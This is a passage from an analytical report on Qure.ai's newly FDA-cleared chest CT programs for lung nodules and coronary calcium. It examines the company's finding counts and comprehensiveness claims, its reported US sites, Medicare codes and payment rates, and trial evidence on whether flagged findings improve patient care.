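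Counting the nodule and the coronary calcium once each would have raised the July total from 26 findings to 28, but the company counts 40. If qCT CAC supplied the last four of those 40, a reader who takes each finding to be a separate abnormality would overcount by about twelve from these two programs alone.

The six categories of qXR-Detect raise a different difficulty because they are regions and types of object, not abnormalities, and one of them is "other". The FDA's letter lists all six in a single indications statement as categories of suspicious area. In this case, though, Qure.ai could have claimed more. Amit Gupta, a chest radiologist at University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center, said in the company's release that a chest X-ray can show more than 100 potential findings. The lung category alone could include nodules, pneumonia and scarring. But the program only marks the area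 and names the category, and the doctor has to work out what is there.

Qure.ai also had some basis for counting six, since it tested the software's accuracy in each category separately. Once the FDA summary for qCT Lung is public, readers will be able to check whether the company did the same there. Ten separate accuracy results would support the company's count much better than one result for detection and a list of features.

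Four of the six categories overlap with older Qure.ai programs:

| Category in qXR-Detect | Earlier program that covers part of it |
|---|---|
| Lung | qXR-LN, for nodules |
| Pleura | qXR-PTX-PE, for air and fluid around the lungs |
| Centre of the chest, including the heart | qXR-CTR, for the heart's width |
| Hardware | qXR-BT, for breathing tubes |

A single pneumothorax can therefore come under two of the company's findings. One program moves the X-ray up the radiologist's list, as AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Qure.ai's AI chest x-ray software* describes, and the other marks the pneumothorax's location. The overlap is greater for nodules, because qXR-LN and qXR-Detect both mark suspicious spots in the lungs on an X-ray, and the FDA's letters give both programs the same regulation and product code.

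qER-CTA looks for blockages in two places, the internal carotid artery and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, but it added only one finding to Qure.ai's count. If the company counts each coronary artery in qCT CAC separately, it is treating arteries in the heart differently from those in the head.

Qure.ai's European total was more than 65 CE-certified indications in February 2026, when its US total was 26. Some of the difference probably reflects a wider range of uses in Europe, because companies often seek narrower clearances in the United States. Without a list for each region, it is impossible to tell how much comes from that and how much from counting uses more finely.

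### How rivals count

HeartLung calls the ten functions of AI-CVD "modules", according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), while DAIC calls them "measurement domains". They include measurements of calcium in the coronary arteries and heart valves, the size of the heart's chambers, and the fat around the heart. A patient can have an abnormal result in one and a normal result in another, so HeartLung's ten are much more like separate findings than qCT Lung's ten are. HeartLung even puts two different vessels, the aorta and the pulmonary artery, in one module.

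The number of findings a company reports can depend heavily on what it counts as one. Riverain's ClearRead CT CAC has seven outputs under one clearance, according to Innolitics' *ClearRead CT CAC*: four artery scores, a total score, a category and an arterial age. All seven concern coronary calcium, so Riverain could count them as one finding or seven.

DeepHealth, an American imaging company, announced a single clearance in September 2026 for a program called Chest XRay, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The program is built on a foundation model, a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Hall's *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026) reports that it detects nodules, pneumothorax, abnormalities in the centre of the chest and other problems. That range sounds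 similar to that of qXR-Detect, which added at least six to Qure.ai's total.

### The most comprehensive AI for chest care?

Qure.ai had made similar claims before the one in the headline of *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances*. In October 2025 it called itself "the most regulatory-approved AI provider in healthcare imaging", and in February 2026 its chief medical officer, Samir Shah, claimed it had the most comprehensive chest X-ray clearances in the world. Neither Pennic nor Hall reported any comparison with rivals to support the latest claim.

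The total of 40 can't directly support the claim, because it includes findings unrelated to the chest. At least four concern the head: bleeding in the brain, skull fractures, midline shift (the brain pushed to one side) and blocked arteries. That leaves at most 36 that can concern the chest, before allowing for overlap.

The number of FDA clearances is a cleaner measure. Qure.ai has 11, eight of them for chest scans. TeraRecon has 14, according to the 510k Database's *K250288 TeraRecon Cardiovascular.Calcification.CT*, but they go back to 1998, so many are older than modern AI. Companies also get a higher count if they split their software into many submissions. HeartLung's ten modules would count as one clearance and Qure.ai's five chest X-ray programs as five.

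Another reasonable measure is how many parts of the body a company's software can assess on one chest CT. AI-CVD covers more than Qure.ai's cleared CT programs, which assess lung nodules and coronary calcium. AI-CVD has modules for the heart's arteries, valves and chambers, the large vessels, the lungs, the liver and bone. But its lung module measures lung density and does not look for nodules, so it would be less useful to a hospital that mainly wanted to find early lung cancer.

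Qure.ai's claim is strongest if "comprehensive" means covering many steps of a patient's care. Its cleared programs handle triage, marking and measurement on chest X-rays, and detection, description and measurement on CT. qTrack tracks patients who need follow-up. None of the rivals above clearly matches that range with the products described here, but they may have others. A proper test would also have to include Aidoc and Annalise, two imaging AI companies with broad product ranges. On this evidence, the claim is plausible but unproven, and it is wrong under the CT measure.

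### What 250 sites could mean

Qure.ai has described the same number as both "hospitals" and "sites". On 23 September 2026, Nasdaq used its Times Square screen to congratulate the company on reaching more than 250 US "hospitals", according to *AI-Native Care Pathways*. Imaging Technology News also reported 250 hospitals, in an article dated 29 November, but the next day's announcement gave the figure as 250 "sites".

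A site can be a hospital, an outpatient imaging centre or a clinic. On its home page, Qure.ai uses "hospitals & clinics" and "sites" for the same worldwide total of 5,500. If it counts US sites the same way, they include fewer than 250 hospitals. It is unclear whether Qure.ai counts a hospital with three buildings as one site or three.

The United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals. If all 250 sites were separate hospitals, Qure.ai would be in about 4% of them. If half were clinics, it would be in about 2%. The share of patients could be higher or lower, since a large city hospital may do many times as many scans as a small rural one.

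The total of more than 20 health systems suggests an average of about 12 sites each, but this is rough because both numbers are minimums and health systems vary widely in size. The home page shows the logos of seven American hospitals and health systems, from Wellstar, which runs several hospitals in Georgia, to Montrose Regional Health, a small system in Colorado. The logos appear under "Partners and Customers", so a logo doesn't show that a hospital has bought anything or which product it uses.

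The number of sites is an even poorer guide to how much they use the software. A hospital that runs qER on every emergency head scan and one that is trying an X-ray program in a single department could each count as one site. Qure.ai also publishes totals for people, which rose from 34 million in October 2025 to more than 50 million on its current home page. But these totals are worldwide, and its 250 US sites are only about one in 22 of all its sites.

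The site figure is also too old to reflect use of the new programs. Qure.ai had reached 250 sites by 23 September, around when the FDA probably cleared qCT Lung and probably before it cleared qCT CAC. Almost all of those sites must therefore have started with other products, though a few may have tried the new programs in research, which can take place before clearance.

The woman with the cough could have her CT at one of the 250 sites without either program analysing it. Measuring how widely hospitals use qCT Lung and qCT CAC would require the number of US sites that have switched on each program and the number of scans it analyses there each month.

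## What Medicare pays for

Qure.ai named billing codes for both programs in its announcement. A hospital needs a code to bill Medicare for an analysis, but having one does not guarantee payment.

### Clearance, code, coverage and payment

Before a hospital earns anything from a program like qCT Lung, four separate things have to happen:

1. **Clearance.** The FDA allows the company to sell the program.
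2. **Code.** The American Medical Association (AMA) or the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, creates a billing code for what the program does.
3. **Coverage.** An insurer accepts that the service is one it should pay for. By law, Medicare covers only care that is reasonable and necessary for diagnosing or treating a patient, plus certain kinds of screening that the law specifically allows.
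4. **Payment.** The insurer sets an amount, which may be nothing beyond what it already pays for the scan.

The FDA cleared HealthCCSng, the rival calcium program, in 2021, but CMS did not create a code specifically for such programs until April 2026.

Some medical software has a billing code but no Medicare coverage or separate payment. *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* (Auble, 2026) mentions software codes with the status labels E1 and N. E1 means Medicare does not pay for the service on an outpatient claim, for example because the law excludes it. N means payment for another service, such as the scan, already includes the software, so the hospital gets nothing extra for using it.

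Companies often blur these distinctions. When CMS created the calcium code and assigned it a payment group, HeartLung AI (2026) welcomed this as "coverage". But the private contractors that process Medicare claims can still reject a claim if they judge that the patient didn't need the analysis.

### The codes for qCT Lung

0721T and 0722T are Category III codes, which the AMA creates for new technology that does not yet qualify for a permanent code. They took effect on 1 July 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Coding changes that will impact radiology practices in 2022*. The AMA normally retires such codes after five years unless it renews or replaces them, so it will probably have to decide on these two by the end of 2027.

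Both codes are for "quantitative computed tomography (CT) tissue characterization, including interpretation and report", according to the reference site Coding Ahead. A hospital bills 0722T, in addition to the code for the scan, when it takes and analyses the scan as part of the same examination. It bills 0721T when it analyses an earlier scan. For the woman with the cough, the hospital would bill 0722T if it ran qCT Lung on her new CT.

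Pennic described the codes as covering lung nodules, but the official wording does not mention lungs, and Coding Ahead shows that 0722T can accompany head CTs. The codes therefore don't settle whether qCT Lung's outputs qualify. Its texture and calcification outputs describe tissue but may be labels instead of numbers, while its volume and diameter outputs are numbers but describe size. Optellum's program, which CMS associates with these codes, fits more easily because it turns the tissue's appearance into a numerical score.

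Scans without nodules are a bigger billing problem. If qCT Lung searches the whole lung and correctly finds no nodules, it has characterised no nodule tissue, so a claim for 0722T would be hard to defend. The codes also require a doctor's interpretation and report, so the program's output alone is not enough.

Medicare usually limits 0721T to one unit per patient per day, according to Coding Ahead. A hospital that analyses three nodules on an old scan can therefore expect one payment, and counting ten findings for qCT Lung brings in no extra money.

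### The code for qCT CAC

CMS added G0680 to its own code set, the Healthcare Common Procedure Coding System (HCPCS), on 1 April 2026. According to HCPCS Data's *HCPCS Code G0680*, the code is for an algorithm's "detection and quantification of coronary artery calcium and/or aortic valve calcification" on a chest CT, with a report. The code does not automatically expire after five years.

qCT CAC fits this description well when it reads a routine chest CT. It does not need to measure calcium in the aortic valve because of the "and/or". On dedicated heart scans the case is weaker, since the standard code for a heart calcium scan already includes measuring the calcium. A hospital that added G0680 would be billing for the same measurement twice.

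Coverage is less certain. HCPCS Data lists the code as subject to special coverage instructions. The woman had her scan for a cough, so if she has no symptoms of heart disease, a Medicare contractor could treat the calcium analysis as screening that Medicare law does not cover. The hospital could reply that the scan was medically necessary and that the calcium was visible on it anyway. CMS does not appear to have issued a national coverage decision on this, so contractors in different regions could decide differently.

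Before G0680 existed, companies also looked to the tissue codes to bill for calcium. Hall (2022), in *New CPT Code May Lead to Wider Use of AI Technology*, reported that Nanox saw the new CT tissue code as a possible route to wider use of HealthCCSng. Hospitals now have a specific code for calcium and should use it, even though it pays far less than the tissue codes.

### How Medicare sets the price

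Medicare pays for hospital outpatient care through the Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS), which applies to about 3,500 hospitals (CMS, *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)*, 2026).

CMS puts services with similar uses and costs into groups called Ambulatory Payment Classifications (APCs). Each ordinary group has a relative weight, which CMS multiplies by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. In 2026, low-dose CT for lung cancer screening is in a group with a weight of 1.1684. The American College of Radiology gives the conversion factor as $91.415, so the hospital receives $106.81 before CMS adjusts for local wages.

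New services have no cost records to calculate a weight from, so CMS puts them in "new technology" groups. Each group covers a range of costs and pays roughly the middle of it. The tissue codes are in the group for $601 to $700, which pays $650.50. This is the $650 that RevealDx quoted for its rival nodule program, according to AuntMinnie's *RevealAI-Lung software secures 510(k) clearance*.

HeartLung AI reported that G0680 is in APC 1492. CMS has used that group for services costing $11 to $20, so the payment would be $15.50.

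| Service | Code | 2026 payment | Proposed 2027 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue analysis of an earlier CT | 0721T | $650.50 | $650.50 |
| Tissue analysis with a new CT | 0722T | $650.50 | $650.50 |
| Calcium analysis of a chest CT | G0680 | Probably $15.50 | Probably $15.50 |
| Low-dose lung screening CT | 71271 | $106.81 | $118.46 |

The 2027 figures for the tissue codes and the screening CT come from the ACR (2026) summary of CMS's July proposed rule. *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026) reports that CMS issued the final rule in early November with a smaller general increase than it had proposed. The final rate for the screening CT is therefore likely to be below $118.46. New technology rates are fixed amounts, so the general increase does not affect them, but CMS could still have moved a code to another group. It is unclear whether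 the final rule kept the software proposals.

In 2026, Medicare pays a hospital about six times as much for a nodule analysis as for a lung screening CT and, if the $15.50 figure is right, about 42 times as much as for a calcium analysis. Neither ratio measures how useful the results are to patients. The hospital gets the same $650.50 for a nodule analysis however accurate the program is.

CMS usually revises new technology payments once it has enough claims. For 2027, for example, it proposed cutting the payment for a new form of radiotherapy from $3,250.50 to $2,750.50, based partly on 47 claims. For the tissue codes, it proposed keeping the current rate of $650.50 instead of setting a new one from claims data. That rate is therefore partly a policy choice, made while CMS works out how to price software.

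### What patients and other insurers pay

Medicare patients who have met their yearly deductible generally owe 20% of the outpatient rate, which is $130.10 for the nodule analysis and about $3.10 for the calcium analysis. Many have extra insurance that pays their share, but someone without it could owe more for the nodule analysis than the hospital receives for a lung screening CT.

The bill might especially surprise patients after lung cancer screening, because those eligible under Medicare pay nothing for the scan. The software has a separate code, so they would probably owe the usual 20% for it. Hospitals can also run such programs automatically, so a patient may not know about the analysis until the bill arrives.

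The rates above apply only to hospital outpatients in traditional Medicare. About half of people on Medicare are in private Medicare Advantage plans, which negotiate their own rates and may require approval in advance. At an independent imaging centre, Medicare's regional contractor sets the price for the tissue codes. Some of Qure.ai's 250 US sites may be such centres, and they could earn quite different amounts from the same analysis.

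Medicare usually makes one payment for a hospital inpatient's whole stay, and using more software does not increase it. CMS can temporarily pay extra for new technology. It approved up to $137.53 per case for a program that flags urgent findings on body CTs, according to the ACR's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change*.

Private insurers make their own decisions, and many treat Category III codes as experimental. Tynbil, a website that compiles negotiated prices, gives these for 0721T at hospitals and other facilities:

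| Insurer | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthem | $272.63 | $583.00 | $1,257.58 |
| Cigna | $267.00 | $416.50 | $459.92 |

Both medians are below Medicare's rate, which is unusual because private insurers tend to pay hospitals more than Medicare does. A negotiated price is what an insurer would pay if it accepted the claim, and contracts often list prices for thousands of codes, including services the insurer rarely or never approves. In its *Coding and Reimbursement Guide* for HealthCCSng, Nanox.AI advises providers to check each insurer's coverage policy for calcium analysis.

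### What a hospital could earn from 1,000 scans

Suppose a hospital runs both programs on new chest CTs from 1,000 outpatients in traditional Medicare in 2026. The figures below include the patients' 20% share, exclude local wage adjustments and use an assumed $15.50 for G0680.

| What happens | Lung analysis | Calcium analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare accepts every claim | $650,500 | $15,500 | $666,000 |
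| Medicare denies a quarter of each type | $487,875 | $11,625 | $499,500 |
| Only 300 scans have a nodule, and Medicare accepts every valid claim | $195,150 | $15,500 | $210,650 |
| Medicare denies every lung claim | $0 | $15,500 | $15,500 |

If Medicare accepted every claim, it would pay $532,800 of the $666,000 and the patients would owe $133,200. Hospitals do not always collect the patients' share.

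The third row is more realistic than the first, because many chest CTs have no nodule worth reporting. The hospital still has to run qCT Lung on all 1,000 scans to find the 300. If Qure.ai charged for every scan, the hospital would pay for 700 analyses it could not bill for.

Neither program has a public US price. In the third row, the hospital would break even if the licence, staff time and billing cost about $211 per scan. If Medicare denied every lung claim, the break-even cost would fall to $15.50. Breaking even therefore depends almost entirely on whether Medicare accepts qCT Lung under the tissue codes. A hospital would be unwise to sign a contract based on the $650.50 rate without first asking its Medicare contractor about this.

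qCT CAC could still be worth buying if the company includes it cheaply with qCT Lung. Patients with a lot of calcium may also need heart tests that the hospital can bill for. That income could make the program profitable, but it would be a good reason for insurers to ask whether those patients needed the tests.

### Why software is hard to price

CMS designed its payment systems around things that a hospital uses up or wears out, such as staff time, supplies and scanners. An algorithm may cost a lot to develop but almost nothing each additional time it runs. Hospitals may pay for it through a subscription, an organisation-wide licence or a fee per use, so the same analysis can cost two hospitals very different amounts.

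Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026) points out another problem with fees per use, which can act as a cost, a royalty and an incentive to use the software more. If Medicare pays $650.50, a company can charge $500 per analysis and still leave the hospital with a profit. The hospital then reports a cost of $500, which seems to justify the high Medicare rate, even though that rate can itself support the high price.

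CMS asked for public comments on the issue in July 2025. In its July 2026 proposal, it adopted the term "Software as a Medical Service" (SaMS) for algorithms that support clinical decisions, to distinguish them from ordinary cloud software. It proposed to apply the term to 36 codes, including the two tissue codes. It would move 21 of the 36 from ordinary payment groups to new technology groups at about their 2026 rates.

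The proposal also included a new status label, O1, which would let CMS track the claims and pay for each analysis separately. CMS asked whether it should reduce the payment when a hospital bills for several analyses together. Under its usual discount, Medicare pays the full rate for the most expensive service and half the rate for each of the others. If a hospital billed for both Qure.ai programs, this discount would reduce the calcium payment by only about $7.75. But a hospital that ran a nodule program and Fibresolve, which looks for scarring lung disease, on the same CT would lose $325.25, because the rate for each analysis is $650.50.

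CMS described all this as an interim policy and promised to keep working on a permanent one.

### Should Medicare pay for each use?

Supporters of separate payment argue that hospitals will not adopt useful software if they have to fund it themselves. A large hospital might be able to spread a licence fee over tens of thousands of scans, but a small rural one might not. Patients at the small hospital may also have more to gain, since a chest specialist is less likely to read their scans. CMS considered including more software in the payment for other services, but concluded that this could interrupt patients' access to it.

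The calcium code is a reasonable example of this argument. A $15.50 payment helps a hospital with the cost but gives it little reason to run the program on patients who don't need it. Even a million analyses a year would total only $15.5 million.

The risk of overuse is much greater for the nodule analysis. A million analyses would cost $650.5 million, of which patients would owe about $130 million. Detection software adds to the risk because it can find the nodules that make a scan billable. A program that marked more harmless spots would create more opportunities to bill unless radiologists rejected those spots. CMS is already worried about rising outpatient costs, which it expects to reach $3,238 per person in traditional Medicare in 2027, up from $1,738 in 2019.

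The other main objection is that Medicare may pay for software before anyone has shown that it benefits patients. Starting in fiscal year 2028, CMS will require every technology that seeks an extra inpatient payment to show a substantial clinical improvement. The outpatient tissue codes have no such requirement, so software with less evidence can earn a company more if hospitals use it on outpatients.

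One alternative is to pay for results. Medicare is testing this in ACCESS, a programme for technology-supported care of chronic disease, in which providers receive full payment only if patients meet health goals. This suits conditions like high blood pressure, which can improve within months. It would be harder to apply to lung nodules, because most are harmless and the benefit of finding an early cancer may take years to appear.

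Medicare could also pay for a limited time while hospitals collect evidence, as it already does for some other treatments and tests. For nodule software, this seems better than paying $650.50 indefinitely or refusing to pay. Hospitals could afford to use the programs, and CMS could lower or end the payment if patients did no better.

The Health Tech Investment Act, a bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced in April 2025, would keep qualifying FDA-cleared algorithms in new technology payment groups for at least five years. Companies would have a more predictable income while they gathered evidence, but CMS would have less freedom to cut a rate that turned out to be too high. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

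## Whether a flagged finding leads to better care

Medicare pays for an analysis whether or not anyone acts on the result. Qure.ai argues that its products also help with the next steps. According to Pennic, Warier said that with the two new programs "a single chest CT informs both lung and heart care", and that the company's platform gets the findings to a specialist. A day earlier, he had acknowledged that "accuracy alone does not translate into better patient outcomes", according to Imaging Technology News.

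His argument depends on the software showing doctors something they would otherwise have missed or left out of the report. Someone then has to act on it, the action has to help the patient, and the benefit has to outweigh the harm to people who had nothing seriously wrong with them.

### What doctors miss or leave out

Radiologists miss nodules on CT, but how many they miss depends on what counts as a nodule. In 2009 Samuel Armato and colleagues asked four chest radiologists to mark every nodule of at least 3 mm on the same 25 scans, then tested them against each other. The scans contained from 15 to 89 nodules, depending on whose marks served as the reference and how many radiologists had to agree. The radiologists' average sensitivity ranged from 51% to 83%.

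Many of the missed nodules would not have mattered, since guidelines recommend no routine follow-up for most nodules under 6 mm. Radiologists miss cancers less often than they miss nodules. In the eyonis LCS reader study, they caught 92.5% of cancers without software, which left little room for improvement, but they knew they were looking for lung cancer. A doctor reading a car crash patient's scan at night might miss more, so software could help more in that setting than in a screening clinic.

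On its marketing page *From Image to Intervention*, Qure.ai claims that its CT software leads to 35% more lung cancer referrals. The page doesn't name the study or give the number of cancers among the extra referrals, so those referrals could be mostly early cancers or mostly false alarms.

Calcium is bright and easy to see, so radiologists are more likely to leave it out of the report than to overlook it. *Reporting the Presence of Coronary Artery Calcium in the Final Impression* (Fisher, Vandehei and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 5,043 routine chest CTs and found calcium on 63% of them. It also checked whether radiologists mentioned the calcium in the body of the report or in the final impression, the short summary that a busy doctor reads first. Patients were more likely to get appropriate treatment with cholesterol-lowering statins when the impression mentioned calcium. The study looked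 back at old records, so radiologists may also have been more inclined to mention calcium in patients who clearly needed treatment.

In other groups of patients, the figure is a little lower. Patel and Williams (2026), in *Coronary artery calcium score*, cite a pooled analysis of 94 studies in which 52% of patients had calcium on a chest CT. A program that reports any calcium will therefore flag about half of patients. Some radiologists may leave calcium out of their reports because it is so common in older patients.

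British guidelines recommend that radiologists grade calcium on chest CTs by eye as mild, moderate or severe, which needs no software. qCT CAC may therefore help more by providing a result every time than by measuring calcium precisely.

### Why follow-up fails

*AI-assisted nodule detection could boost early lung cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) cites US studies which found that two out of three patients with an incidental nodule do not get appropriate follow-up. Follow-up can fail in many ways. The radiologist may not recommend a next step, or the emergency doctor who ordered the scan may never see the patient again. The woman with the cough needs another CT in 6 to 12 months, but she may feel well by then, and it's possible that nobody will notice if she doesn't come.

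A calculation supports Warier's view that detection is not enough. Suppose ten patients have early cancers, radiologists find 80% of them, and a third of those patients get proper follow-up. Fewer than three of the ten benefit. Raising detection to 95% would increase that to just over three, while doubling the follow-up rate instead would increase it to more than five. The real gain from better follow-up would probably be smaller, because doctors are more likely to follow up the nodules that look most dangerous.

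### How qTrack works

Qure.ai described qTrack to Healio (2024) as a platform for managing lung nodules found on several types of scan. The company launched a new version on 29 November (*Qure.ai Unveils Next-Generation Care Coordination Platform and New AI Reporting Capability*, 2026), the day before it announced the two clearances.

According to Pennic, qTrack combines image analysis with large language models and AI agents, and checks scan results against the patient's electronic health record. Large language models can interpret and write text, such as a radiologist's report. AI agents use these models to carry out a series of steps, such as creating a task and later checking whether someone has done it.

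Hospitals can build and test their own care protocols in the new version and then run them, Imaging Technology News reported. For the woman with the cough, that could work as follows:

1. qCT Lung measures a 7 mm nodule, and the radiologist confirms it in the report.
2. A language model extracts the nodule's size and texture from the report and looks for her smoking history and any earlier scans in her record.
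3. The hospital's protocol gives the next step, a CT in 6 to 12 months.
4. An agent creates a task for a nurse or doctor, who arranges the scan.
5. If she misses the appointment, the agent creates another task.

This is an illustration, since Qure.ai has not published a full description of the steps. But the system can send tasks to staff when a report calls for more tests or a patient misses a visit, according to the Polish news article *Ponad 250 szpitali korzysta z AI. Ma pisać opisy badań za lekarzy* from Geekweek Interia.

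Pennic describes the specialist referrals as "clinician-overseen", so doctors should still decide whether the nodule is real, whether the patient needs a scan or biopsy, and whether to refer her. It is unclear whether a clinician has to approve every step or only has the chance to object. A nurse will probably notice if a language model creates a task by mistake, but if the model wrongly classifies a nodule as stable for years and closes the case, there may be nothing to prompt anyone to look.

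qTrack has no known FDA clearance and may not need one. US law exempts administrative software from medical device rules. It also exempts some software that advises doctors, provided they can check the reasons for the advice themselves. Neither exemption covers software that analyses medical images to diagnose disease, which is why qCT Lung needed clearance. A version of qTrack that only sends reminders would probably be exempt, but one that automatically determined which patients no longer needed follow-up would have a much weaker case for exemption.

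A hospital can't assume that the FDA has tested qTrack just because it cleared the programs that supply the scan results. Each hospital can also write its own protocol, so good results at one would not guarantee good results at another.

### What tracking achieves

National Jewish Health, a hospital in Denver, introduced standard phrases for describing nodules and a computer registry that prompted patients and doctors. Timely follow-up rose from 46% to 55%, according to Health Imaging's *How one hospital bolstered incidental lung nodule follow-ups*. The hospital made both changes together, so the registry may account for only part of the increase. The hospital also treats more high-risk patients than most.

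Qure.ai claims in *From Image to Intervention* that qTrack "facilitates follow-ups for 78% of patients with incidental pulmonary nodules". That would be impressive next to Denver's 55%, but the company does not give the rate before qTrack. It also does not define a follow-up, which might include appointments that were arranged but never attended.

The company's totals are also hard to interpret. Geekweek Interia reported that, according to the company, its lung care platform analysed about 1.1 million scans over the past year and identified about 64,000 incidental nodules. Five American health systems have used qTrack to coordinate care for more than 12,500 patients. The nodule and patient counts may cover different hospitals and periods, so they can't be used to calculate a follow-up rate. Neither shows how many patients saw a specialist or had cancer.

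PINPOINT, a pilot at six hospitals in the Netherlands, Italy, Spain and Portugal, gives a fuller count. The hospitals ran nodule detection software on every chest CT, and a web-based clinic tracked the patients whose nodules needed follow-up. McNulty does not name the software's maker.

| Stage | Patients | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had a chest CT | 65,344 | |
| Software flagged something | 40,954 | 62.7% |
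| Managed in the nodule clinic | 619 | 1.5% |
| Diagnosed with lung cancer | 10 | 1.6% |

All ten cancers were at an early stage, which is encouraging. But the cancer rate of 1.6% is for patients in the clinic, and the summary line above McNulty's article wrongly gives it as the rate for "flagged patients". About one in 4,100 of all the patients the software flagged was diagnosed with lung cancer through the clinic.

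The hospitals used the detection software throughout, but they did not use the clinic consistently, so some patients who needed follow-up were probably missing from the 619. The pilot also had no comparison group, and radiologists might have found some or all of the ten cancers without the software. Researchers are now comparing the programme with an earlier period to see whether it leads to more early diagnoses, though other changes in the hospitals' care could also affect the result.

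### Telling patients about calcium

There is much stronger evidence that telling people about incidental calcium changes their treatment. In NOTIFY-1, researchers used an algorithm to find calcium on old chest CTs and randomised 173 patients who were not taking statins. In one group they notified the patients and their doctors, and the other group had usual care. Patel and Williams give the results after six months:

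| Result | Notified | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a statin | 51.2% | 6.9% |
| Had a heart stress test | 11.6% | 2.3% |

The notified patients also had lower cholesterol and saw their primary care doctors more often. They did not have more cardiology visits or more invasive tests of the coronary arteries.

The result is good news for qCT CAC because the trial resembled how a hospital might use the software. But the researchers contacted both the patient and the doctor, and a calcium score on the second page of a report might have much less effect. The trial was also too small and short to show whether the treatment prevented heart attacks.

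### Whether finding lung cancer early saves lives

The best evidence comes from two large screening trials. The National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), whose main results appeared in 2011, enrolled about 53,000 Americans aged 55 to 74 with a long history of smoking. Half had three yearly low-dose CTs and half had chest X-rays. The CT group had 20% fewer lung cancer deaths, or about three fewer per 1,000 people.

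NELSON, a Dutch-Belgian trial published in 2020, compared CT with no screening and judged nodules mainly by volume and growth. After ten years, men in the screening group had a 24% lower rate of death from lung cancer. Deaths from all causes were about the same in the two groups, but the trial was too small to detect a modest difference.

These results don't carry over directly to incidental nodules, because both trials tested the effect of giving people regular CTs they would not otherwise have had. The woman with the cough has her CT either way, so qCT Lung can only help if it shows something the radiologist would have missed or misjudged. If radiologists already catch nine of ten cancers, perfect software could help them catch at most one more.

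The patients also differ from those in the trials. Many people with an incidental nodule have never smoked, so a flagged nodule is less likely to be cancer. Others had the scan because of a serious illness and may be too frail for lung surgery. The trials had staff to organise follow-up, which many hospitals lack.

Qure.ai reasonably responds in *Closing the Gap Between Image and Intervention* that most people diagnosed with lung cancer never met the screening criteria. A scan for another reason may be their only chance of an early diagnosis. An early cancer in a fit patient is likely to be treatable regardless of how doctors found it. This makes a benefit plausible, but the trials can't show how large it would be.

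### LungIMPACT, a trial of Qure.ai's X-ray software

LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of Qure.ai's chest X-ray program qXR at five English hospital trusts, is the best test of whether the company's software speeds up care. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by primary care doctors.

At each site, the researchers randomly chose the days on which qXR moved suspicious X-rays to the top of the list for immediate reading. On other days, these X-rays stayed in the normal queue. Readers could see the software's marks every day, so the trial tested only the effect of moving X-rays up the list.

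| Median time from X-ray | With priority | Without priority |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To any later CT | 53 days | 53 days |
| To CT, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the time to the report changed significantly. The two-day difference in time to diagnosis could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% faster to 16% slower. Cancers were also no earlier in stage on the days with prioritization.

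The 13 hours saved at the start probably made little difference because patients then had to wait for a CT. Only 172 patients had a CT on the same day as their X-ray. In an earlier trial that did not use AI, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results straight for a CT. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*).

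Those two results support Warier's argument that the steps after detection matter most. They also suggest a limit of qTrack, which can remind staff to book a CT but can't make a scanner available.

LungIMPACT also provides some evidence on whether software finds cancers that readers miss. Of the 558 people with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that qXR had flagged but the reader had reported as normal:

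| Reader's report | qXR | Cancers | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

If the readers had acted on qXR's flags, some of those 53 people might have been diagnosed two months sooner. But the readers could see the marks and had chosen not to act on them. The researchers knew of only a few definite reader errors, and qXR may sometimes have flagged something unrelated to the cancer. Acting on every such flag would also have sent many healthy people for a CT.

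The trial is only indirect evidence about qCT Lung, which reads CT scans and is not claimed to reorder a queue. The trial also did not compare care with and without AI. A trial that Amit Gupta described in *Closing the Gap Between Image and Intervention* addresses the question more directly. It will count the extra CTs and biopsies that AI detection leads to, and the cancers that doctors diagnose earlier.

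### Treating incidental calcium

According to *Age-Dependent Efficacy of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium on Pre-CAG Chest CT*, the 2026 American cholesterol guideline recommends starting a statin for people with a calcium score of 1 to 99, whatever their cholesterol level. The guideline also counts calcium on a routine chest CT as evidence of early artery disease that doctors must take into account. If that summary is right, the woman's moderate score would be a strong reason for her doctor to discuss a statin.

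British guidelines are more restrained. If a patient has any coronary calcium, the doctor should review risk factors such as blood pressure and smoking, then treat the patient under the usual prevention guidelines. Calcium alone is not a reason for more heart scans in a patient without symptoms, according to Patel and Williams.

*Coronary Artery Calcification on Non-Cardiac Gated CT Thorax Scans* goes further than the British advice and suggests prompt CT angiography, a scan with dye that shows narrowed arteries, for selected hospital patients with moderate or severe calcium. Some of these patients will have serious narrowings, but finding and opening them may not prolong their lives. The British advice seems safer for patients without symptoms until a trial shows otherwise.

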